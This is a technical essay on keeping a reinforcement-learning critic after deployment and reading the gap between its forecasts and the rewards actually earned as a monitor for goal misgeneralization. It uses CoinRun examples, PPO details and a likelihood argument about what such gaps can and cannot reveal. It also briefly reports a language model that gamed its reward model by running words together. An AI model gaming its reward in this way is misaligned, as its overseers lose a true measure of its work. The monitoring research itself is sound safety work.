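# Keeping a trained critic after deployment as evidence about a policy's learned goal

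## What a critic forecasts, and why it might say something about goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The part of the agent that chooses actions is the *policy* (or actor). In modern systems it is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each available action. Many methods also train a second network, the *critic* (also called the value network or value head), which takes the state and outputs a single number that forecasts how much reward the policy will collect from then on. After training, developers deploy the policy and usually delete the critic, which does not choose actions.

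If the critic were kept instead of deleted, it might provide evidence about what the policy has learned to pursue. A policy can score perfectly in training while pursuing something that merely coincided with reward there, and its designers may not find out until conditions change. A saved critic would predict how much reward the policy should receive, and the designers could compare that with the reward it actually receives.

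### Return and forecast in a small game

A toy version of CoinRun, a platform video game that researchers use to study how agents generalize, is enough to define the terms. Each level is a corridor of five squares. The agent starts on square 1, and in training the coin is always on square 5, at the right-hand end. Taking the coin gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode, which is one full play of the game.

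The *return* from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then until the episode ends. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma), usually a little below 1, for every step of delay. A policy that always steps right takes the coin on its fourth move, so with γ at 0.9 its return from the start is 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29. From squares 2, 3 and 4 the return is 8.1, 9 and 10. Real training runs tend to discount less. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set γ to 0.999 for their CoinRun agents. At that rate, a coin worth 10 taken on the hundredth move adds about 9.06 to the return from the start.

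The critic estimates the average return of the policy as it actually behaves, including its mistakes and hesitations. Suppose the policy steps right only half the time and otherwise stands still. It always reaches the coin eventually, but late, so its average return from square 1 is about 4.98. A correct critic for this policy outputs 4.98 there, even though the best possible policy would earn 7.29.

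The forecast also doesn't describe what the policy "wants". In the training levels, a policy that heads for the coin makes the same moves and earns the same return as one that heads for the right-hand wall, so 7.29 is the correct forecast for both. Training fits the critic to rewards, so its target doesn't distinguish between the two aims.

The same interpretation applies to language models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, 0 for a wrong one, and no discounting. The return from any point in a solution is therefore the final reward, so the critic's ideal forecast is the probability that the current policy will finish correctly, given the text so far. A different policy continuing from the same text would have a different probability of finishing correctly, so the ideal forecast would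 also differ.

### How training uses the forecasts

Reward often arrives long after the action that earned it. The critic helps training decide which actions deserve reinforcement before the outcome is in, and the main tool for this is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error. In words, it is the reward just received plus the discounted forecast for the next state, minus the forecast for the present state:

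δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward for the step, V is the critic's forecast, and sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are the current and next states. The forecast is zero once an episode has finished.

For the policy that stands still half the time, the correct forecasts are 4.98 on square 1 and 6.09 on square 2. A step right from square 1 gives a TD error of 0.9 × 6.09 − 4.98, about +0.50, and standing still gives 0.9 × 4.98 − 4.98, about −0.50. The two must average to zero because a correct forecast is itself an average over the policy's actions. Training needs the signs, which show that stepping right turned out better than the policy's average and standing still worse. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) calls this difference from the average the *advantage* of an action, and shows that with a correct critic the TD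 error is an unbiased estimate of it.

If the critic is incorrect, the estimate is biased. Generalized advantage estimation addresses this by adding up the TD errors from the present step onward, shrinking the weight on each by a further factor of γλ. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the parameter λ (lambda) controls how much the estimate relies on sampled rewards and how much on the critic. At λ = 0, only the one-step TD error remains. At λ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, and over a complete episode the sum reduces to the return minus the forecast for the starting state. Langosco and colleagues used λ = 0.95, a common compromise.

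*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which builds a training loop around such estimates. The current policy plays for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm computes an advantage estimate for each action, then adjusts the policy to make actions with positive estimates more probable and actions with negative estimates less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set proportion, for instance 20%, in one round. The algorithm also trains the critic in each round to reduce the squared difference between its forecasts and targets computed from the new data. The updated policy then plays again.

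The critic's forecasts guide the policy's training, and the policy's behaviour supplies the critic's training data. The critic is therefore fitted to the states that this policy visited and the rewards that followed, and its forecasts for other states are extrapolations.

A critic can also predict returns accurately when the policy is performing badly. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a variant of PPO whose reward collapsed during training. Late in each run, after the collapse, the critic still explained more than 95% of the variance in the returns on the training batch.

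### Three faults behind a missing coin

Now suppose the agent plays levels where something has changed. The *intended goal* is what the designers meant the reward to make the policy pursue, which here was taking the coin. "Reach the right-hand end" is a *proxy goal*, meaning that it coincides with the intended goal in training but can diverge from it later.

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a policy stays capable in new conditions but pursues a proxy goal and so earns little of the intended reward. For example, when the coin is moved to a ledge halfway along the level, the agent clears every obstacle but runs under the coin and stops at the right-hand wall.

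In a *capability failure*, a policy earns little reward in new conditions because it can no longer act competently. For example, the agent might head towards the coin in new levels with wider pits and fall into the first pit.

In a *critic-only error*, the critic's forecast is wrong, but the policy still pursues the intended goal as well as before. For example, the forecast rises to 10 because a new block beside the starting square resembles the end wall, but the agent still takes the coin on its fourth move and earns 7.29.

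The line between the first two faults is less sharp than the examples suggest, and the two papers that did most to define it do so differently. Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's path looks goal-directed. They compare two probabilities for the path. One averages over a range of reward functions that an agent might be pursuing. The other averages over a range of "devices", which are policies that map observations to actions without an objective. They count the case as goal misgeneralization if reward is low and the first probability is higher on average. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which they take to mean that a little further tuning would get it to do so.

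The added condition matters for the coin on the ledge. Suppose the agent runs to the right perfectly well but has never learned to jump high enough to reach the ledge. Under the first definition, this is goal misgeneralization, since the behaviour is purposeful and the reward is low. Under the second, it is a capability failure, unless the agent could learn the jump quickly. The stricter definition seems better here, because an engineer who wants to know whether the goal went wrong first needs to know that the agent could have achieved the right one.

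Both definitions identify a policy's goal from its behaviour. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that theirs requires no internal representation of a goal and no "desire" to pursue one; a policy has a goal, in this sense, if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well. They illustrate the difference between competent and incompetent failure with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and has learned to do so by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it made no progress and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly. Incoherent behaviour would usually have scored 0 or 1 in that environment, so the competent failure was much worse than the incompetent one, which is the main reason to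 distinguish them.

In principle, Langosco and colleagues' comparison of probabilities can distinguish the two kinds of failure. They constructed paths in a small gridworld to imitate each kind. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.067 for a path imitating an agent that had lost its way. But they concede that useful assumptions about the range of possible goals are hard to specify, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. A source of evidence that takes less computation would therefore be useful.

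### The proposal

Engineers would save the critic at the end of training and run it, unchanged, beside the deployed policy. In each state, they would record the critic's forecast and the rewards the policy then collects. The *shortfall* is the forecast minus the realized return, so it is positive when the policy earns less than the critic predicted. Under the proposal, a persistent positive shortfall in new conditions counts as evidence that the policy has learned a proxy goal.

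The word "persistent" is needed because single episodes are noisy. The half-hesitant policy, with a correct forecast of 4.98, will sometimes step right four times in a row and earn 7.29, for a shortfall of −2.31. At other times it will hesitate more and earn less than forecast. In familiar conditions, only the average shortfall over many episodes should be near zero, so only a departure of that average from zero would be meaningful.

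When the coin is on the ledge, the policy that always steps right runs to the wall and earns nothing. The critic forecasts 7.29 at the start, so the shortfall is 7.29. The TD errors show how much of the shortfall arises at each step, because over a complete episode the shortfall equals minus their discounted sum. If the forecasts keep their training values up to square 4 and drop to zero at the wall, the first three TD errors are zero and the fourth is −10. Discounted back three steps, the fourth error is −7.29, so the whole shortfall arises when the agent reaches the place where the coin used to be. If the log stops before the episode ends, the sum has to include the critic's forecast for the last state in place of the remaining rewards. If that forecast is too high, it can hide part of the shortfall.

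The critic is appealing because it is the only trained part of the agent that outputs expected reward as a number. The policy outputs action probabilities, which don't directly show expected reward. The critic makes its estimate before the outcome is known, and it is already available once the agent has been trained.

Researchers have also used critics beyond their usual purpose. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) splits the forecast into one part for each component of the reward, so that designers can diagnose learning problems during development. Li and colleagues freeze a trained critic and use its output as the reward for further training. Neither treats the forecasts as evidence about which goal a policy has learned.

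Three different faults can produce the same shortfall. The toy game could have three new levels. In the first, the coin is on the ledge and the agent runs past beneath it. In the second, the coin is in its usual place, but the agent falls into a pit in front of it. In the third, a solid block seals off the coin, and the agent goes up to the block and tries every way round it, but no policy could have done better. If none of these changes affects the critic's forecast at the start, every level gives a forecast of 7.29, a return of 0 and a shortfall of 7.29. The first level shows goal misgeneralization, the second a capability failure and the third a critic-only error. A short theoretical argument confirms that the shortfall alone cannot identify its cause, and in the CoinRun experiments the critic learned a proxy of its own.

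## Why critics are discarded, and what keeping one requires

Anyone trying to measure a shortfall on an agent already in use would probably find that its critic is unavailable. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, reported that most researchers and engineers who train language models with PPO deploy only the policy, and either never save the critic's checkpoint (the file that holds its weights) or don't release it. The practice has continued. Li and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that developers who do train a critic discard it once training ends. Both are general statements about the field, without a count of releases.

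### Where the critic gets lost

Critics seem to be discarded late. Training software saves the critic to disk during a run, because a crashed PPO run can't resume properly without it. verl, AReaL and NeMo RL, three libraries for training language models by reinforcement learning, all do this. verl's *Using Checkpoints to Support Fault Tolerance Training* shows a checkpoint folder in which the critic has the same layout as the actor. AReaL's recovery checkpoints include a critic folder if the run uses a critic. NeMo RL's asynchronous checkpoints save the policy and value state together, according to NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*.

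Converting a training checkpoint into a model that other people can load tends to leave out the critic. OpenRLHF has a separate option for saving the value network. An older version of the verl page describes a conversion tool that supported value models for only one of the library's training backends. In a forum thread titled *How to export .onnx or .pt file of the Value Network?*, a user of ML-Agents, the toolkit for training agents in the Unity game engine, could find only the actor's network and asked where the critic was. The user wanted it for what it might reveal about the agent's behaviour. In a thread on PyTorch's forum, *How to save a trained model in a PPO sample*, one user advised another to save the value network too, and the other replied that it didn't seem to be used at test time.

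Some published models include a critic. AMindToThink's *ppo_with_value14*, for example, has one in its own folder beside the policy. A copy of the PPO code from TRL, Hugging Face's training library, contains template text for a model's description page that explains how to load the value head (Hugging Face's *ppo trainer*). A developer who might want the critic later is safest keeping the last full training checkpoint as well as the exported model.

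### Why developers drop it

The agent can run without the critic because the policy alone chooses its actions. The critic's memory use matters more during training. PPO on a language model typically requires loading three or four models into memory at once, as Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) point out in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. These are the policy, a frozen copy of the model it started from, a reward model that scores finished texts, and the critic.

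In this setting the critic is often as large as the policy. According to Li and colleagues, many developers stopped training critics because of the resources this requires and because the critic's estimates seemed too unreliable to justify the effort. Instead, developers usually have the policy answer the same prompt several times and compare each answer's reward with a baseline computed from the group. The baseline applies only to that prompt, so training leaves no critic to save. Li and colleagues report that recent reasoning and agentic systems are trained without a critic.

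Other training methods never produce a critic. Direct preference optimization, which Huang and colleagues describe as one of the most widely used alternatives to PPO, fits the policy to pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy another agent's actions. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) began with a policy for the dungeon game NetHack that had learned by copying a rule-based bot over 115 billion game steps. For agents like these, someone would have to fit a critic afterwards, which is a different test from consulting one that was trained alongside the policy.

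Some critics couldn't run in deployment even if someone kept them, because they take inputs that only the training simulator supplies. These are called *privileged critics*. *EVOL* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) trains a policy that recommends a sequence of concepts for a student to study. The policy receives an estimate of the student's mastery at the start and must choose the whole sequence then. The critic receives the mastery estimate as the simulator updates it after each simulated exercise. Only the policy is for deployment, because a tutoring system can't observe how mastery changes before the student has practised.

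That objection rules out only live use. After the student has done the exercises, a monitor that works from logs could feed the real answers to the same mastery model and run the critic. The comparison would still be imperfect because the simulated students answer correctly whenever their estimated mastery of a concept is above 0.5 and wrongly otherwise. Real students are less regular, so a gap could appear even if nothing is wrong with the policy.

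### What keeping one costs

*Sense Once, Serve Many* (Vu, 2026) reports how many parameters critics add in a small system. Its agents control a wireless base station that also performs radar-like sensing, and they decide whether each sensing request should join an existing session, start a new one, wait or be refused. The deployed network has 288,519 parameters. The standard PPO version, with its critic, has 306,450, about 6% more. A variant with additional critics has 346,569, about 20% more than the deployed network.

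Vu also timed action selection on an ordinary processor handling one observation at a time. The standard version took 2.777 milliseconds without its critic and 2.883 with it, about 4% longer. For the variant with additional critics, the time rose about 11%, from 2.778 to 3.093 milliseconds. The times with critics come from the full research implementation, which may do other work besides evaluating critics, so they are more likely to overstate the added time than to understate it.

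Keeping the critic takes few extra resources here because it uses the output of an encoder that the policy needs anyway. The NetHack model has a similar design, with one shared network feeding a policy head and a value head. Keeping a language model's critic takes more, since it is often a whole second network. The weights file that AMindToThink uploaded takes 495 megabytes, and a critic with 7 billion parameters would take about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

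Running such a critic takes less compute than its size suggests. It can produce forecasts for every token of a finished response in one pass, as Li and colleagues' critic does in training, whereas generating the response takes one pass per token. A monitor could also examine only a sample of responses. The compute required is a fair reason not to train a critic, but a weak reason to delete one that already exists.

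### Better outputs, monitoring and goals

A developer might keep a critic to improve the agent's outputs, to monitor the agent for trouble, or to find out what goal the agent has learned. Liu and colleagues argue for keeping it to improve outputs. A language model normally generates text by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from the policy's probabilities. Their method, PPO-MCTS, adds Monte-Carlo tree search, the look-ahead procedure that helped the AlphaGo programs play Go at a superhuman level.

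Before choosing each token, PPO-MCTS builds a tree of possible continuations by running a fixed number of simulations, S. A simulation starts from the text so far and moves down the tree. At each node s it takes the token a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′))

Here Q is the current estimate of the return after adding the token, p is the token's probability under the policy, N counts visits, s′ is the node the token leads to, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. The second term favours tokens that have high probability under the policy but that the search has seldom tried. When the search reaches an unexplored node, it adds the policy's most probable next tokens as branches, and the critic forecasts the return from that partial text. The search then updates the estimates along the path back to the start with this forecast. After S simulations,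 it picks the actual next token according to how often it visited each candidate.

In one task, the model had to continue a negative passage in a positive tone. Sampling from the policy alone succeeded 52.4% of the time, and PPO-MCTS succeeded 86.7% of the time. In the reverse task, continuing a positive passage in a negative tone, success rose from 65.3% to 91.1%. On prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, the worst toxicity score per prompt fell from an average of 0.188 to 0.124. Gains for a chatbot were smaller, with a win rate 5 percentage points higher in human evaluation. In the negative-tone task, however, human raters judged the ordinary samples more on topic in 50% of comparisons and the PPO-MCTS texts more on topic in 30%.

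The critic contributed to these gains. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with the reward model, success in the positive-tone task fell to 81.0%. But the critic did not help choose among finished texts. Picking the best of 50 by its output gave 51.5% success, no better than picking one at random, while picking by the reward model gave 72.2%. This is probably because PPO trains the critic on unfinished texts, so its output after the final token has no training target. A shortfall should therefore be calculated from forecasts made earlier in the text.

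The search is also slow. By a simple estimate, it is 2S times slower than ordinary sampling, where S is the number of simulations per token, or 100 times slower at the 50 simulations used for tone. Reusing parts of the tree reduces this somewhat.

A critic can be useful for monitoring if its forecasts or TD errors change when something goes wrong, whatever units they are in. Using it to infer a policy's goal also requires the forecast and the reward to be in the same units, because the size and direction of the shortfall matter and both depend on that match. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers save value models to improve generation, but don't discuss what the forecasts might reveal about goals.

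Using the critic to steer a search can conflict with using it as evidence about the policy's goal. The critic forecasts the return of the policy acting alone, and an agent guided by search is no longer that policy. Its return may be higher than the forecast because the search helps, or lower because a search for high forecasts tends to find texts that the critic overrates. A developer who wants evidence about the policy's goal would do better to keep the critic out of the agent's decisions, at least in the episodes used for measurement.

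### What to save with the critic

A critic forecasts the return of one policy, so the developer also needs the matching policy checkpoint and the rule that turns the policy's probabilities into actions. Vu's agents sample their actions in training but choose deterministically in deployment. In the five-square corridor, if a policy steps right with probability 0.9 and otherwise stands still, the correct forecast at the start is about 6.97. If the deployed version always takes the most probable action, it earns 7.29, and the extra 0.32 comes from the change in how actions are chosen, not from the policy's goal.

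Critics from different points in the same training run aren't interchangeable either. Li and colleagues calculated the threshold on the critic's output that best separates right answers from wrong ones. It ranged from 0.462 to 1.082 across nine checkpoints from one run, although the output is nominally a probability.

*Normalization* is the rescaling of numbers before a network uses them. Some PPO programs subtract a mean from the reward and divide by a standard deviation, so the critic forecasts the rescaled reward. If both constants stay fixed, as in the version Liu and colleagues describe, saving them is enough to undo the rescaling. A related step called whitening is harder to undo because it rescales the rewards in each training batch by that batch's own standard deviation, so no single constant converts the forecast back into raw reward. Liu and colleagues switched whitening off when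 they retrained their tone and toxicity models, but they had trained the chatbot with it on and had to use an approximation. The statistics used to normalize the critic's inputs must also be saved. Vu's program computes them for observations from the first batch of experience and then freezes them, so one saved copy is enough.

The logged returns also have to use the same discount factor the critic was trained with. For the CoinRun agents, γ was 0.999, so a log that adds up rewards without discounting would count a coin taken on the hundredth move as 10 instead of 9.06, and a correct critic would appear to underestimate the return by 0.94.

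Training rewards often include terms that the designers don't care about for their own sake. *Shaping* terms are extra rewards that guide the agent towards the main one. PPO for language models usually also subtracts a penalty at each token for departing from the starting model. Summed over a text, the penalty averages β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. With no discounting, the return is then

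return = score − β × KL

where the score comes from the reward model.

Leaving the KL penalty out of the logged reward can create a shortfall where none exists. Huang and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β to 0.05 and the discount factor γ to 1. They show one text with a score of 4.5, and the KL divergence was around 50 in one run of their smallest model. If we combine these numbers for illustration, the return is 4.5 − 0.05 × 50 = 2.0, which is also what a perfect critic forecasts. A monitor that logs only the score records 4.5, so the shortfall (the forecast minus the logged score) is −2.5. Suppose the engineers see this on familiar prompts, assume the offset is constant, and add 2.5 to every shortfall. On new prompts, the score is the same but the policy stays closer to the starting model, with a KL divergence of 10. The perfect critic now forecasts 4.0, so the shortfall is −0.5,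 and the engineers' correction turns it into a false shortfall of 2.0.

| | Familiar prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Penalty (0.05 × KL) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| True return, and correct forecast | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Forecast minus score | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| After adding 2.5 | 0 | 2.0 |

The corrected log shows a shortfall of 2.0, although the critic is exactly right and the policy's texts score as well as before. Including the penalty would make the shortfall zero in both columns. Without the correction, leaving out the penalty would instead hide a real shortfall of up to 2.5 on the familiar prompts.

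To include the penalty, the developer has to keep the starting model and the value of β. Some programs adjust β during training, and Liu and colleagues note that its final value is often lost. Others set negative per-token terms to zero before applying the penalty, so the developer also has to keep the training code or its settings.

Time limits can produce errors just as large. Suppose an agent earns 1 on every step, γ is 0.99 and training stops each episode after 100 steps. The correct forecast at the start is about 63.4 if training treats the stop as a real ending, and 100 if it treats the stop as an interruption and uses the critic's forecast in place of the later rewards. A monitor that compares the discounted rewards from 100 logged steps with the second critic's forecast would find a false shortfall of 36.6.

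For language models, the limit is a maximum length. Huang and colleagues give a fixed score of −1 to any summary that doesn't end within it. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, 26.5% to 28.5% of responses hit the training limit of 5,120 tokens, while 1.1% to 1.8% hit the testing limit of 12,288. A critic trained under the shorter limit would tend to underestimate the reward the same policy earns under the longer one.

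A privileged critic needs its extra inputs, so the developer must save the simulator component that computes them and log the data that component requires. In the tutoring example, the developer would save the mastery model and log each student's answers in order.

Even with all of this, the average shortfall in familiar conditions may not be exactly zero. The developer therefore needs a baseline from training-like episodes that the critic was never fitted to, because the critic will look more accurate than it is on its own training data. These episodes also show how much the shortfall varies by chance. For the policy that steps right half the time, returns have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.13. An average shortfall of 0.1 could easily be chance, but one of 1 would be hard to attribute to chance. Li and colleagues calibrated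 their critic on 512 responses from the policy they paired it with.

The reward may be the hardest thing to carry over into deployment. A game's score is available wherever the game runs, but in many tasks the reward comes from something that exists only in training, such as a simulator or reference answers. Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward would be unavailable during generation in three of their four tasks, and used the critic's output in its place. That is reasonable in a search, but it would make a shortfall meaningless, because the critic would be checked against itself.

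A saved reward model avoids this circularity but may be wrong. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with their smallest model, the policy learned to produce summaries with the words run together. Those runs earned a higher training reward than the others, yet a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written references less than 20% of the time. A critic trained alongside that policy would have learned to predict the high reward, and a log based on the reward model would probably show little or no shortfall. To catch such a failure, someone has to measure the result that the reward was meant to track, for instance by having people judge a sample of the deployed policy's outputs.

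## What a gap between forecast and reward can show in theory

A critic forecasts the return of one particular policy, and this limits what a shortfall can mean. Let V(s) be the retained critic's forecast in state s, and G the return that the deployed policy goes on to collect. Let J(s) be the mean of G over many episodes that continue from s in the new conditions. The shortfall in a single episode splits into two parts:

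V(s) − G = [V(s) − J(s)] + [J(s) − G]

The second bracket is luck, and it averages to zero because J(s) is the mean of G. Over many episodes, this leaves

average shortfall from s = V(s) − J(s)

J(s) is also what a correct critic would output. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a perfect critic predicts the mean return, so the difference between the return and the forecast averages zero. A persistent shortfall therefore always means that the critic is wrong. It may be wrong because the policy pursues a proxy goal, because the policy has lost its skill, or because the environment now gives less reward. The size of the gap alone doesn't show which of these is the cause.

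The identity holds for each state separately. If the forecast is 5 too high in half of the new levels and 5 too low in the other half, the average gap is zero even though the critic is wrong in every level. Engineers would need to group episodes by kind of level before averaging.

### When a proxy goal leaves no shortfall

In a hypothetical version of the coin game, the coin is worth 10, there is no other reward and no discounting, and the agent takes the coin in 90% of training levels. The correct forecast at the start of a training level is therefore 9. In new conditions, the average shortfall of the return below the forecast equals the drop in the mean return from 9 minus the drop in the mean forecast from 9, so it measures only the part of the loss that the critic failed to forecast.

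| Case | Forecast | Mean return | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Proxy goal, coin still beside the end wall | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Proxy goal, coin moved, loss not forecast | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Proxy goal, coin moved, loss forecast | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Capability failure, loss not forecast | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Capability failure, loss forecast | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Critic-only error, coin often out of reach | 9 | 4 | 5 |
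| Critic-only error, forecast too low in odd-looking levels | 4 | 9 | −5 |

The proxy goal produces a shortfall in only one of its three rows. When the coin stays beside the wall, running to the wall earns the full reward, so there is no shortfall. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls such a level *non-distinguishing*, meaning that every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. In a deployment made up only of non-distinguishing levels, the average shortfall could stay at zero for years.

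The row where the critic forecasts the loss is a bigger problem for the proposal. A critic that correctly predicted that this policy would run past the coin would output 4, matching the return. The shortfall therefore reveals less as the critic gets better at predicting a misdirected policy. A forecast of 4 might also be right by accident, if the critic's output drops in any level that looks unfamiliar.

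### Three stories with the same log

Suppose engineers deploy the agent on new levels, play each level once, and log only the initial forecast and the final return. The forecast is 9 every time. At least three explanations would fit a mean return of 4.

In the *proxy story*, the agent runs toward the end wall and ignores the coin, which now lies at a random place. In 40% of levels the coin is in the agent's path, and the agent picks it up by accident. Langosco and colleagues computed a base rate of this kind for CoinRun, namely how often a policy would hit the coin if the coin were invisible to it.

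In the *pit story*, the agent heads for the coin, but the new levels have wider pits and it dies in 60% of them.

In the *sealed-coin story*, the agent is as capable as before and still takes 90% of the reachable coins. Only 4 in 9 levels have a reachable coin, so its success rate is 4/9 × 0.9, or 40%.

In every story the return is 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, and the average shortfall is 5.

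Detecting the shortfall takes few episodes. A yes-or-no outcome with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) uses to score training levels. For a coin worth 10 and taken 40% of the time, the standard deviation of the return is 10 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.9. Over 25 episodes the standard error of the mean is 4.9/5, or about 1, so a shortfall of 5 is about five standard errors from zero. If the agent were still taking 90% of coins, the chance that it would take 10 or fewer in 25 levels would be roughly one in a billion.

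Telling the stories apart is another matter. The probability of k coins in n episodes is

C(n, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k episodes succeed. The formula is the same for all three stories. The *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the log under one explanation divided by its probability under another, is therefore exactly 1 for any pair of stories, whatever k and n are. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the log are the odds before multiplied by this ratio, so they don't move.

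The shortfall is still evidence for a proxy goal in a weaker sense. Suppose the engineers initially give 85% probability to "nothing is wrong" and 5% to each of the three stories, then observe 10 coins in 25 episodes. This result is about 140 million times more probable under any of the stories than under "nothing is wrong", so the probability of each story, including the proxy goal, rises from 5% to about 33%. After another 25,000 episodes, the probability of a proxy goal will still be about 33%.

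The exact tie depends on the chosen success rates, and real faults won't match so neatly. But a difference in rates helps only if the engineers know beforehand what rate each story predicts. Suppose they have calculated that a policy that ignores the coin reaches it by accident in 40% of episodes, and they consider every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely under the pit story. Ten coins in 25 episodes are then about four times as probable under the proxy story as under the pit story. This modest evidence comes from the returns and the calculated base rate. The critic adds nothing, because its forecast is 9 under both stories.

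Playing each level twice would distinguish between the stories in some versions of them. The agent would succeed both times in 40% of levels if it always runs the same route to the wall, in 36% if coins are sealed, and in 16% if each death is an independent accident. But if the wide pits kill the agent every time in the same 60% of levels, the figure under the pit story is also 40%. Repetition helps show whether failures come from fixed features of a level or from chance, which is a different question from whether they come from the agent's goals or its skills.

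### What the timing of the loss adds

A log of every step contains more than a log of starts and totals. As in the example of the coin on the ledge, the discounted TD errors add up to the shortfall with its sign reversed. For an episode of three steps:

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ − V(s₀)

The forecast for the second state has a plus sign in δ₀ and a minus sign in γδ₁, so it cancels. The forecast for the third state also cancels, and the forecast after the end is zero. Schulman and colleagues derive the version for episodes of any length.

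The cancellation is algebraic, so it holds for any V, even a table of random numbers. The sum of the TD errors therefore adds no information beyond the shortfall, and any new information is in how that sum is spread over the episode. A large negative TD error marks a step where the critic's output fell without a reward to account for the fall, which may be earlier or later than the step where the policy went wrong.

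What pattern each story predicts depends on what the critic's output responds to. Two idealized critics mark the range. The output of a *coin-sensitive* critic is 9 while the coin is ahead of a living agent and 0 once the agent has passed it. The output of a *position-only* critic ignores the coin and rises from 9 at the start to 10 at the end wall. Assume that the agent can't turn back, that an agent without a coin waits until time runs out, that the log treats the time limit as a real ending, and that the sealed coins are beside the wall. The episodes in which the agent gets no coin then look like this:

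| Story | TD errors of a coin-sensitive critic | TD errors of a position-only critic |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy story | −9 as the agent passes the coin | +1 in total on the way to the wall, −10 when time runs out |
| Pit story | −9 at the fatal jump | Between 0 and +1 on the way, then −9 to −10 at the fatal jump |
| Sealed-coin story | −9 when time runs out | +1 in total on the way to the wall, −10 when time runs out |

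Every cell adds up to −9 because the episode has a forecast of 9 and a return of 0. In the sealed-coin story, the agent also dies in about 4% of all levels while heading for coins it could have reached. Those episodes resemble the pit story.

With a coin-sensitive critic, the loss falls at a different point in each story: at the coin, at the pit and at the time limit. This is the best case for the proposal. With a position-only critic, the losses are identical in the proxy story and the sealed-coin story. Only the pit story differs, and an ordinary log would show those deaths without any critic. Discounting spreads the loss out slightly. At γ = 0.999, a forecast that stays at 10 while the agent waits at the wall gives a TD error of −0.01 on every step, so over 500 steps of waiting about 39% of the drop occurs before time runs out. This happens in the same way in the proxy and sealed-coin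 stories.

Even with the coin-sensitive critic, different behaviors can produce the same pattern. An agent that jumps for the coin, misses and lands beyond it produces a drop at the coin, just like an agent that ignored it. So does a capable agent that finds the coin sealed off and moves on. An agent that dies in a pit before reaching the coin produces the same pattern whether it was running for the wall or for the coin. Engineers can use the timing to find where in the episode to look, but they still have to examine what the agent was doing there.

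The coin-sensitive critic is also odd to want, because its output must depend on the coin in the right way while being wrong about whether this policy will take the coin. Training on levels in which the policy runs past the coin would teach the critic that dependence, but it would also correct the mistake, and the forecast would drop to 4. The diagnostic works best with a critic that has learned what earns reward but not how this policy behaves.

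Trained critics may not produce either pattern, because their forecasts can be too flat. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with a reward only for the final answer. They then stopped responses at intermediate points and had the policy finish each one many times, using the share of correct finishes to estimate the true value at that point. This share often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's forecast hardly moved or, in some cases, moved the other way. They found the same flattening in FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and it was worse on larger grids.

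Part of their explanation is the loss function. With no discounting and a single final reward R, training gives every position in a response the same target. If the forecasts are v₁ to v_T and their mean is v̄, then

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the forecasts within the response, so the loss penalizes any change in the forecast from one position to another. This can't be the full explanation, since the correct forecasts still minimize the loss averaged over enough responses. The penalty matters when training falls short of that ideal. Li, Yan and colleagues also point out that neighbouring positions share nearly all their text, so training on them moves the critic's weights in nearly the same direction and pulls the forecasts together.

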